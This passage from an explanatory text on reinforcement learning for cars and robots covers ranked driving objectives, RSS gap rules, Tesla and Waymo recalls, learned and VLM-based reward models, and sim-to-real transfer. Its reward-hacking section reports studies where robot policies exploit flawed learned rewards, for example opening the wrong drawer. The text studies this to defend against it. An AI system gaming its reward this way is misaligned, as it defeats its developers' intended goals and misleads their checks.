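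A ranking can also contain choices that many people would dispute. In another of the paper's examples, the car must hit either an obstacle in its own lane or an oncoming vehicle in the other. The rulebook puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ahead of avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car hits the obstacle. Taken literally, this ranking would make a car accept a severe crash that was someone else's fault to avoid a scrape that was its own fault.

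### When a strict order stops the car

In a strict order, a lower rule matters only when the higher ones tie. Ties are common in the rulebook examples, where many paths involve no collision and score exactly zero. But a learned value function produces noisy estimates that are almost never equal, so the top objective determines nearly every choice. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that a car might then give up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance, or stay still.

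One method trains a policy that treats small differences between actions as ties. Its neural network has a separate output for each of five objectives, ranked from safety through risk, lane keeping and progress to comfort. Safety covers collisions and leaving the road, while risk covers near misses and clearance. Each output predicts the spread of returns an action might bring, from worst to best, instead of only the average. For each objective, the algorithm takes the best value that any action achieves at each point in the spread and combines these values into an ideal. It scores each action by its average distance from that ideal. If two actions' scores differ by no more than a set tolerance, the next objective decides between them.

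Suppose braking, slowing down and keeping speed score −0.10, −0.15 and −0.60 for safety. A strict ranking of objectives selects braking, which has the highest safety score. With a tolerance of 0.2, braking and slowing down tie, and keeping speed is ruled out. If the two also tie on risk and lane keeping, slowing down is chosen because it makes more progress. The ranking also affects training, because the network learns to estimate future progress using only next actions that the higher-ranked objectives allow.

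Abouelazm and colleagues tested the method at simulated junctions without traffic lights, using three junctions that the policies had not met in training. These are the results in the densest traffic, averaged over three training runs:

| Policy | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 43.4% | 53.8% | 2.6% |
| Separate estimates, then averaged | 39.1% | 60.4% | 0.4% |
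| Full order, tolerance 0.4 | 45.5% | 51.2% | 3.2% |
| Full order, tolerance 0.2 | 63.7% | 35.3% | 0.7% |
| Risk and lane keeping unranked, tolerance 0.2 | 64.2% | 34.3% | 1.4% |

Estimating the objectives separately did not help by itself, because averaging the estimates again let progress and comfort make up for danger. The order helped a great deal at a tolerance of 0.2 but hardly at all at 0.4, so the designer still has to tune the tolerance carefully. When the team used the order to choose actions but not in training, collisions fell slightly further, to 33.5 per cent. But in about 4 per cent of runs, that car did not reach its goal, crash or leave the road, compared with less than 1 per cent when training also used the order. Excessive caution may explain the difference.

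Even the best policies collided in about a third of runs. Ranking safety first makes a policy favor the action predicted to be safest, but its predictions of what other traffic will do can still be wrong.

### Hard limits outside the policy

Developers can also check the policy's output against fixed limits before the car acts on it. The best-known set of limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed in 2017. Its formula for the gap to the car ahead assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and that one's own car first speeds up during its response time and only then brakes:

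safe gap = v × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v + a × ρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B

Here v is the car's own speed, u the speed of the car ahead and ρ the response time. The car accelerates at a during the response time and then brakes at b or harder, while the car ahead brakes at B or less. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), ρ is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the safe gap is about 40 metres. When the gap is smaller, the car has to brake, whatever action the policy selects. RSS has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and places where a pedestrian may be out of sight. Under its assumptions, there would be no collisions if every road user obeyed the rules. If only one car obeys them, it can still be hit, but it does not cause the crash. Censi and colleagues see their ranking of collisions by fault as expressing the same idea.

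The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are correct. Assuming that the car ahead can brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared reduces the safe gap from 40 metres to 15, but the following car may then hit a vehicle that brakes harder than expected. If it keeps 40 metres in dense traffic, other drivers will pull into the gap and it will have to drop back each time. The check also cannot protect a pedestrian whom the sensors have missed.

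Turning traffic law into hard limits creates a different problem, because a fixed ban on crossing a double line would block the escape path in the rulebook example. Distance limits leave out much of the law, since a car can illegally pass a stopped school bus while keeping a safe distance from everyone its sensors detect.

### Priorities that became public

Recall reports, which manufacturers file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), offer a rare view of the priorities in commercial cars. The Tesla and Waymo reports below are evidence of behaviour that a company chose or failed to specify correctly. They do not disclose reward functions or show that reinforcement learning produced the behaviour, so they do not prove a fault in reinforcement learning.

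From October 2020, Tesla deliberately allowed cars testing its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software to make "rolling stops", passing through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), Tesla lists seven conditions for this. The owner had to have enabled the feature in the profile settings, the junction had to be an all-way stop and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and the speed limit on every approach had to be 30 mph or less. In effect, Tesla ranked keeping the car moving above the legal duty to stop when it judged the danger to be low.

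Tesla decided on the recall in January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA, and disabled the feature in 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no related collisions or injuries, and chief executive Elon Musk wrote that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). A year later, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles with the software. The examples of unsafe behaviour in that notice again included incomplete stops, according to Fortune (2023).

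Owners can choose a driving profile instead of overriding the car's speed themselves. Tesla has described its "Mad Max" profile as having higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than its "Hurry" profile, according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. NHTSA asked Tesla for information about the profile in October 2025. Tesla reposted a social media post that described the mode as weaving "through traffic at an incredible pace, all while still being super smooth", according to Carrier Management (2025). The post praises both speed and comfort, but a car can provide both while breaking the speed limit. NHTSA's position was that the person behind the wheel remains responsible for obeying the law.

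That same month, NHTSA had opened a wider investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) cites 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, mostly about cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes. It does not link the reports to any driving profile. In January 2026, NHTSA (2026) gave Tesla until 23 February to supply some of the information it had requested. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating whether to grant a separate petition, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

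Waymo's school bus recall involved a conflict between two priorities, staying stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that both features had existed for some time without causing the behaviour that led to the recall, until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The software then classified some cars that were stopping for a bus as blocking it or another priority vehicle, and they drove on. The reliability of a ranking of rules therefore depends on the predictions it uses.

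Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. By 17 November 2025 it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they would no longer prioritize moving out of the way over staying stopped for the bus.

Violations continued, and the immediate cause of at least one was false information given to the car, which correcting the order of priorities does not fix. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was picking up students. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator.

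In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the recall, which covered 2,895 vehicles, had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo finished the update. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, and the total number of incidents is not public. Without that number and the distance driven, outsiders cannot tell whether violations became rarer. The periods before and after the update also differ in length, since the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update and NHTSA opened its review almost a year after the update.

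## Rewards learned from data or written by language models

A driving simulator tracks the position of every car, so it can detect collisions and measure the distance covered. A robot folding a shirt in a real room has only its camera images and joint readings, which don't directly measure the quality of the fold. A person could judge each attempt, but a single experiment can produce thousands. Developers therefore fit a reward to a smaller number of human judgements, or use a large pretrained model to judge the recordings. When training in a simulator, they can also have a language model write the reward as code.

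### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Most people would struggle to mark folded shirts out of 100 consistently, but they can easily say which of two shirts is neater. A *preference-based reward model* turns such choices into scores. It is usually a neural network that gives each trajectory a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts two scores into the probability that a person chooses trajectory A over trajectory B:

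probability of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Suppose attempt A leaves one crease in the shirt, attempt B leaves a sleeve hanging out, and the model scores them 2 and 1. The formula then gives a 73 per cent probability that a person chooses A. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the person's choice. It is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more. If nine people in ten choose A, the scores settle about 2.2 apart, where the formula gives A a probability of 90 per cent.

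Only the difference between the scores matters, so 102 and 101 would fit the choices as well as 2 and 1. The scores rank trajectories like those in the comparisons, but the robot cannot determine from them whether the shirt is folded well enough to stop.

Collecting comparisons is slow because developers usually do it in rounds. In each round, they train a policy on the current reward model, record what it does, ask people to compare the new trajectories and update the reward model. On the road, a takeover can also supply a comparison between what the car was doing and what the driver did instead. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use imaginary trajectories, so they don't have to record any. Language models propose a few quantities that matter, with a plausible range for each. For a highway drive, these might be travel time and the number of near misses. Software then makes up pairs of drives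 that differ in at most two quantities. Several reward models predict which drive the labeller will prefer, and the labeller compares the pair on which the predictions differ most.

In simulation, this worked at least as well as learning from real trajectories. But a known reward function or a language model supplied the preferences, so the experiments do not show how well people can judge imaginary drives.

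### Judging the video

A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, can judge a video against the robot's instruction without new comparisons for each task. A *success detector* answers whether the robot completed the task, and a *progress estimator* gives a number for how far it got. *TOPReward* (2026) needs no extra training because it uses the probability a VLM assigns to the task being complete as the reward. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) notes that progress estimates can also help to monitor robots and filter training data. Progress estimates differ from a value function, such as the one used to retrain π0.6*, because a value also depends on which policy will continue the attempt.

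Most of the recordings available for training show successful demonstrations. The easiest way to label them is by elapsed time, so that the image 3 seconds into a 10-second demonstration counts as 30 per cent progress. As Liu, Wang and colleagues point out in *Yuheng* (2026), a model trained on such labels associates progress with arm movement and the passing of time. Its score keeps rising even when the robot stalls or drops something.

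To correct this, developers add failures to the training data. In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a reward from a small set of demonstrations and reported a fivefold improvement in real two-armed robots. Their method includes playing demonstrations backwards to teach the model that progress can fall, but a rewound video does not show what a failure such as a dropped cup looks like.

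Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, train a model to score a robot's attempt at a task from 1 to 5. They create examples of failure by keeping a video and changing its instruction, so a recording of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut videos short to create partial successes. When they trained the smaller version of the model without the artificial failures, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

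*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combines progress labels with comparisons between trajectories. Its dataset contains over a million trajectories, many of them failures without a progress score. The model learns from such a failure by comparing it with a success at the same task. With progress labels alone, the model's ranking of failed, poor and successful attempts scored 0.31 for agreement with the correct ranking, on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding comparisons raised the score to 0.54, and including the failures raised it to 0.64.

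Both teams used their models to train real robots by reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates over 20 trials, so each trial accounts for 5 percentage points.

| Task | Before training | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as judge | RoboReward as judge | Robometer as judge | Person as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 10% | 50% | not tested | 75% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 45% | 80% | not tested | 90% |
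| One-stage task | 20% | not tested | 55% | 85% | not tested |
| Two-stage task | 20% | not tested | 20% | 70% | not tested |

The first two rows come from Lee and colleagues and the others from Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, who used the smaller version of RoboReward. In their tests, RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, made errors that a person would notice at once. It gave 5 out of 5 for a drawer that stayed closed, 2 for one the robot had opened, and 5 for a toy monkey still hanging above the towel.

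These models can do well on their developers' own tests and poorly elsewhere. On RoboReward's own benchmark of 2,831 human-checked attempts, the larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error of 22 models, 0.67 points against 0.69 for GPT-5 mini. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, asking only whether the robot had succeeded. The score was the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.5. RoboReward scored 0.62, and the best model, the general-purpose Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. All five specialised detectors scored below the general models they were built from. No model exceeded 0.60 on precise assembly, where success can depend on a gap a few pixels wide. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success".

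Newer general models are good at comparing finished attempts but still miss setbacks. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 reward models and ways of prompting general ones on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, picked the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, while random guessing would have done so less than half the time. But when GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of images, it recognised only 36 per cent of the moments when the robot lost progress, and two thirds of the setbacks it reported had not happened. When given the images in sequence, it raised fewer false alarms but recognised only 24 per cent of setbacks. Misplacing an object was especially hard to detect because the movement looked like success. None of the models could report that the camera did not show enough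 to judge.

These results support using the models to select recordings more than using them to reward every step. People also still decide what the scores mean. In RoboReward's scoring guide, an attempt that misses one minor requirement gets 4 and one that misses a major requirement gets 3, so someone has to decide which requirements are major. When a robot closes a drawer, touching it could reasonably count as 20 or 60 per cent of the task, so the model from Liu, Wang and colleagues takes key images from one demonstration, each with a percentage that the operator can choose. If the images stand for 0, 40 and 100 per cent and the model matches the current view to them with probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, progress is the weighted average, 48 per cent. On the team's own benchmark, the larger version outperformed earlier specialised models by more than 10 percentage points and beat GPT-6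 Astra.

### Reward code written by a language model

In a simulator, software can read the position of every object, so a language model can write an ordinary reward function that uses those values. Eureka, a 2023 system, searches for reward functions automatically. A language model writes several, reinforcement learning trains a policy on each, and the language model uses the results to write the next set. A successor, DrEureka, also has the language model choose how to vary the simulator's physics.

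Eureka needs a *fitness measure*, a score for how well each trained policy did the task. This measure serves as the true reward, while the generated reward code provides the guidance that makes learning possible. Someone still has to define the fitness measure, and for an instruction such as "win races while maintaining good sportsmanship", that may be no easier than writing the reward by hand.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, replaced the fitness measure with a VLM's preferences. Their system trains a driver for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 in repeated rounds:

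1. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the instruction and a commented list of the variables available in the game. It writes several reward functions, each a weighted sum of simpler terms. Software tests whether the code runs and returns any error messages for correction.
2. From the second round on, the system checks how each reward ranks pairs of earlier drives. It keeps the rewards that agree best with the preferences already collected.
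3. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on each remaining reward.
4. A VLM, GPT-4.1, compares the policies in pairs, using video and driving data. The Bradley–Terry formula turns its choices into a ranking.
5. A person watches the best policy and comments on it in words. The comments, the winning reward and its values during training go into the next prompt.

The filter in step 2 saves time because training is slow. GT Sophy, an existing system that drives better than expert players, takes about ten days to train on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Policies in the search received a fifth of that training, and only those using the final reward received the full amount. The resulting drivers were competitive with GT Sophy, whose reward had taken experts a long time to refine. The main test used one car on one track, and one of the researchers supplied all the human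 comments. The team ran the search ten times but took its detailed racing measurements only from the five best runs.

*Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar loop to overtaking, merging and crossing junctions without traffic lights. One VLM sets the goal for the next stage of training. Others analyse the task and write a reward and a matching set of traffic situations, such as denser traffic or left turns. The policy trains on these, another VLM reviews the results, and the system saves a record for the next stage. In the CARLA simulator, this approach had higher success rates than the methods it was compared with. The team also tried it on real hardware.

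Here the fitness measure is the proportion of runs that succeed. On its own, this measure treats a crash and a timeout as equally bad, so a search for higher fitness could select a reward that leads to more crashes but fewer timeouts. The engineers who chose the measure therefore decided how much a crash matters, even though the language model writes the reward.

Asking a language model for a reward function without the loop works less well. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this, the function often agreed no better with the intended reward when the model was given an extremely detailed description of that reward than when it was given none.

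### How a policy exploits a learned reward

A learned reward scores some good actions too low and some bad actions too high. Because training searches for high scores, the policy tries the underrated actions less often and repeats the overrated ones, which become more common with each round. Trial and error also leads to situations that were absent from the reward model's training data, such as a gripper resting against a closed drawer, where the errors can be large.

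In a simulated nut-assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the vision-language model often reported success too early, so the policy's reward climbed during training even though the policy never completed the task. According to *SOLE-R1* (2026), this is the main way general-purpose models such as GPT-5 fail as rewards. They miss brief events, misjudge objects partly out of view and give credit for being close to the goal.

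A policy can exploit a reward even as it gets better at its task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle of several drawers, with Robometer's estimate of success as the reward. For comparison, they trained policies on the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened. They then ran the policies on a real arm without further training.

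| Training reward | Right drawer, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Right drawer, real | Wrong drawer, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on corrected images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training on Robometer raised the success rate and nearly tripled wrong-drawer failures on the real arm. RoboReward had a similar effect in simulation. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14 per cent of attempts, so the robot did not have to learn a new behaviour to fail this way.

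Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the problem. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time, because most failures achieved almost nothing and were easy to recognise. The figure was only 54 per cent when the failures were all wrong-drawer failures, little better than chance.

A formula for training that keeps the policy close to its starting point shows why both outcomes became more common:

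new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and a larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started. On average, Robometer gave successes 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt received its group's average and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures from 14 to 23 per cent. Both would replace attempts in which the robot achieved little. Wrong-drawer failures can become more common without scoring higher than successes, as long as they score higher than the attempts they replace.

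### Defences and their limits

The most direct defence is to label the policy's own attempts and retrain the reward model on them, much as DAgger does for imitation. Luo and colleagues trained a success classifier on correct labels from the simulator. Using this classifier as the reward raised the success rate without increasing wrong-drawer failures. On a real robot, people would have to label the attempts, and one training run in this study had 5,040 of them.

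Checking the reward before training requires far fewer labels. The team recorded between 120 and 512 attempts by the starting policy, labelled the outcomes and had the reward model score them. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. This rule was right in all nine cases, and the researchers made seven of the predictions before training. In a cube-stacking task, they predicted that wrong-cube failures would become more common in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, the share of attempts in which the robot stacked the wrong cube rose from 20 per cent before training to 69 per cent after. In the other two, the robot stopped making that mistake.

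In simulation, the researchers could also correct the reward without labels. After each attempt, software reset every object not named in the instruction to its starting position and re-rendered the images for Robometer to score. An attempt that had opened only the wrong drawer then appeared to have achieved nothing. This removed almost all of the increase in wrong-drawer failures, including on the real arm (last row of the table). A robot training in a real kitchen can't use this method, because software can't reset the objects there and re-render the images.

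An *ensemble* uses several reward models and accepts a high score only when they agree. It helps if the models make different mistakes. In Navasardyan and colleagues' test, pairs of detectors shared only 28 per cent of their errors on average, yet a majority vote of the best three scored just 0.78, against 0.76 for the best single detector in the same comparison. In the drawer task, RoboReward gave wrong-drawer failures the same average score as successes, 0.95, so adding it to Robometer would not have solved the problem.

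In the drawer task, keeping the policy close to a reference policy, such as the one it started from, would only have slowed the damage, because wrong-drawer failures grew steadily as the policy moved away from the reference.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate how much restraint is necessary. They assume that the proxy used in training has a known correlation r with the true reward when the reference policy is in control. Many possible true rewards fit that assumption, and their method trains the policy to do well under the worst of them. The guaranteed improvement over the reference policy is

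true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(D − proxy gain²)

The gains are in standard deviations under the reference policy. D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the reference policy's, and is zero if they are the same. Suppose training raises the proxy by 1 and D is 2. With a correlation of 0.8, the true reward rises by at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. With a correlation of 0.6, the lower bound falls to 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so the policy could be worse than before. The policy could also be worse with a correlation of 0.8 if D were 5, which would lower the bound to −0.4.

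In five test environments, the method achieved better worst-case results than an earlier one that penalised departures from the reference policy but relied on a single proxy. The guarantee does not apply if the new policy does anything that the reference policy never does, and learned rewards are least reliable in those cases. Developers also have to estimate r, which requires some measurements of the true reward.

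Even then, someone has to decide what the true reward is. Liu, Sun and Zheng count a policy as reward hacking if its true reward falls below the reference policy's. If only opening the right drawer counts, the policy trained on Robometer is not hacking, because its success rate in simulation rose by 10.2 percentage points. If the penalty for opening the wrong drawer equals the reward for opening the right one, the policy is hacking, because wrong-drawer failures rose by 10.9 points and its true reward fell slightly. Opening the wrong drawer may do almost no harm if it holds socks, but could do much more if it holds medicines.

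## Why skills learned in simulation fail on real robots, and how they are transferred

A robot can learn by trial and error on its own hardware, as Wayve's car did, but real trials are slow, break parts and need someone to reset the scene. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid called TOCABI learned to walk in 983 million training steps, at 125 steps a second. One real robot would have needed 91 days of non-stop walking, plus the time to pick up its roughly 100 kg body after every fall. The team instead used a simulator that ran 4,096 copies of the robot at once. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reports that a four-legged robot called ANYmal learned to walk in a similar simulator in under four minutes on flat ground and about 20 on rough ground.

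A policy trained in simulation may fail on a real robot if it depends on something the simulator gets wrong. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) separates the differences between simulation and reality from the loss of performance they cause. No simulator can be exact, but a policy can still transfer if it tolerates the differences.

### What differs on the real robot

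| | Typical simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Rigid bodies touch at points, with simplified friction | Materials deform, and surfaces stick, slip and separate |
| Motors | The commanded turning force arrives at once | The force lags, gears have play and the battery limits the power |
| Sensor noise | Random, with a fixed spread | Depends on motion, temperature, lighting and surface |
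| Appearance | Clean surfaces and an ideal lens | Lens flare, distortion and fine textures |
| Delays | Almost none | Commands arrive late, and messages can get lost |
| State | Exact positions, forces and friction | Only sensor readings |
| Reward | Calculated from the exact state | Estimated from sensor readings |

Contact causes the most trouble in tasks such as grasping and assembly, where a small error in the simulated friction can change whether an object slips. Errors in simulating the motors matter more when a robot moves fast. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, trained ANYmal to run at about 4 metres per second in simulation, but the real robot reached only about 3, because its battery could not supply more than 32 amperes. They also measured a delay of 7.5 milliseconds between command and response. Manufacturers add to the problem by building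 filters and safety limits into their motors that customers often cannot access.

Exact state information is useful in training but unavailable afterwards. One solution is to give it only to the value function, which is needed only during training. In Bjelonic and colleagues' system, the value function received 353 numbers, including ground friction and the height of the surrounding terrain, while the policy received 48 that the real robot could measure or estimate. Another solution is to train a "teacher" policy on the exact state, then train a "student" policy to copy the teacher's actions from sensor readings alone.

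A simulated reward can also count the wrong thing as success. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a robot inserts a part, and the simulator may record a success when the part reaches the right depth, even if it would not hold in a real fixture. Better physics would not correct this, because the definition of success is wrong. If training continues on the real robot, the reward usually has to come from a person or a learned judge, whose errors then affect the reward.

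### How small errors add up

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how far a policy's simulated return can be from its real one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1 per step:

difference in return ≤ ε_R ÷ (1 − γ) + γ × ε_T ÷ (2 × (1 − γ)²)

Here γ is the discount factor and ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward for one step, in any state. The other error, ε_T, is the sum of the absolute differences between the simulated and real probabilities of each possible next state, taken for the current state where that sum is largest. If a robot never falls in the simulator but really has a 1 per cent chance of falling at each step, the probabilities of falling and of staying upright are both wrong by 0.01, so ε_T is 0.02.

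Suppose ε_R is 0.01 and γ is 0.9. The reward term is 0.01 ÷ 0.1 = 0.1, and the dynamics term is 0.9 × 0.02 ÷ 0.02 = 0.9. The simulated and real returns can therefore differ by at most 1, when the highest possible return is 10. If γ is 0.99, the two terms are 1 and 99. They add up to 100, which is also the highest possible return, so the lemma gives no useful bound. The dynamics term is much larger than the reward term because one wrong step can change every step after it.

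Lobel and Parr proved a tighter limit, which comes to 0.92 and 50 in these two cases. A simple example shows that it cannot be tightened further. A robot earns a point for every step it stays upright. It never falls in the simulator, but in reality it has a 1 per cent chance at each step of falling and staying down. When γ is 0.99, its real return is about half its simulated return. At 50 steps a second, this robot would fall after two seconds on average, so an error of 1 per cent per step is large.

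The lemma suits situations with a list of possible outcomes better than it suits smooth movement. If the simulator predicts that a foot will land at exactly 10.0 cm and it lands at 10.1, the two predictions have no outcome in common, and ε_T takes its highest value, 2. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version that uses the distance between the predicted and actual states instead. It holds only if

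γ × L × (1 + P) < 1

where L is the most that a small difference between two states or actions can grow in one step, and P is the most that the policy's action can change in response to a difference between states. When γ is 0.99, L × (1 + P) has to stay below about 1.01. A robot balancing on two legs is unlikely to meet this condition, because a slight lean soon becomes a larger one.

### Why training makes the errors worse

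The lemma compares the same policy in two environments, but training selects the policy that scores highest in the simulator from many candidates, which can double the loss. In the example with a limit of 1, the simulator may score the best policy for the real robot 1 point too low and a worse policy 1 point too high. Training can then choose the worse policy even if its real return is almost 2 points lower.

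A simulator whose errors average to zero across all policies can still overrate the policy that training selects. Suppose it overrates half of all possible gaits by 10 points and underrates the rest by 10. The gait with the highest score will probably be an overrated one. Training also searches for such gaits, just as it searches for actions that a learned reward scores too high. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation simply by exploiting modelling errors, and can then endanger people near the real robot.

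The effect resembles reward hacking, but the reward may describe exactly what the designers want. The policy earns it in ways that the simulated physics allows but the real robot cannot reproduce. Errors in the policy can also stay hidden because they have no consequences in simulation. In *HuMBLE* (2026), humanoids that learned from recorded human motion kept their ankles too stiff. This caused no problem on the simulator's flat floor, but on real ground the robots often stumbled when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. The team solved the problem by making the simulated floor uneven.

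A simulator has to be most accurate for the movements that the policy ends up using, and these change during training. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend a cycle in which developers make the simulator as accurate as they can, train the policy to tolerate the remaining errors, test it on the robot, correct the simulator and train again.

### Domain randomisation

*Domain randomisation* varies the simulator from run to run. Each run uses new values for properties such as friction, mass and delay, drawn from set ranges, and the policy learns to earn a high return on average across these variations. If the real robot's properties fall within the ranges, it should be just another variation. In a 2017 experiment, researchers instead randomised textures, lighting and camera positions, and a detector trained only on the simulated images could locate real objects to within about 1.5 cm.

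For TOCABI, Cha and colleagues varied the ground friction and the mass of each body part by up to 40 per cent, the centres of mass by up to 3 cm and the delay by up to 10 milliseconds, among other properties. With the resulting policies, the robot walked well on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, but it fell with every one of them on a gym mat 6 cm thick.

The researchers explain this by showing that any change to a simulator's friction or masses has the same effect as adding a certain turning force at the joints. The simulator's formulas limit which forces can arise this way. For example, no choice of mass or friction makes a rigid joint springy. They therefore added forces directly. In each run, a small neural network with random weights converted the robot's current state into up to 50 newton metres of extra turning force at the joints. The network did not learn. It produced disturbances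 that varied with the robot's movements in ways the simulator's own settings could not.

Policies from every training run with this method crossed the mat. A simpler method, which added random forces unrelated to the robot's movements, worked in only some runs. In a simulated test, the team added springs to the joints, which none of the methods had included in training, and commanded the robot to walk at 0.8 metres per second. With standard randomisation, it collapsed in two of three runs and made no progress in the third. With the new method, it walked at 0.36 metres per second. The new method gave better coverage by adding a different kind of variation, which wider ranges for the same properties would probably not have achieved.

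Wider ranges can also make a robot too cautious. Suppose a robot can take long or short steps. Long steps move it at 2 metres per second on a normal floor but make it fall on a slippery one. Short steps move it at 1.2 metres per second on both. If a tenth of the simulated floors are slippery and a fall counts as a speed of zero, long steps average 1.8 metres per second and training favours them. If half are slippery, long steps average only 1.0 and training favours short steps. The real robot then takes short steps everywhere, even in a building with no slippery floors. Some methods train for the worst cases instead of the average, so they favour short steps however rare slippery floors are. According to He and Xu, this is worthwhile when conditions are unknown and failures are expensive, but otherwise it needlessly reduces performance.

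Developers can limit the drawbacks of randomisation by starting with narrow ranges and widening them as the policy improves, as OpenAI did in 2019 for a robot hand that handled a Rubik's Cube. *HuMBLE* kept the floor flat for the first half of its teacher policy's training so that the robot learned natural movements before training on rough ground. For precise or fast tasks, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the robot's important properties first and randomising only what remains uncertain.

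### Measuring the robot

*System identification* uses recordings of the real robot to set the simulator's properties. Bjelonic and colleagues needed only about 20 seconds of recordings per robot. They held the robot's body fixed in the air, swung all its joints at gradually increasing speed and recorded their positions. They then replayed the same commands on 4,096 simulated copies, each with different settings. A search program kept the settings that reproduced the recorded movements most closely, tried variations on them and repeated the process for 10 to 24 hours.

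The search fitted one delay for the whole robot and four numbers for each joint: its resistance to acceleration, damping, friction and an error in its measured position. A robot with 12 joints therefore has 49 numbers to fit. The list is deliberately short because if two settings affect movement in the same way, the recordings cannot show which one is wrong.

The team trained three walking policies for ANYmal with the same reward. They varied pushes, ground friction and terrain, but not the robot's own dynamics. The policy trained without a motor model lost control after about three seconds, and a safety crane caught the robot. The policy trained with the fitted settings walked at about 0.85 metres per second when commanded to walk at 1. So did the policy trained with a *learned motor model*, a neural network that predicts the force a motor will really produce. A 2019 version of that network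 needed about four minutes of data from joints with force sensors, which many robots lack.

A fitted setting can work without being physically correct. For one hip joint on another robot, the fitted resistance to acceleration was about four times what the motor itself should have had, partly because it also compensated for errors in the modelled weight of the leg. Such settings may become wrong when the motor software changes or when the robot warms up or wears out. The fitted settings also did not include the battery limit that held ANYmal to 3 metres per second.

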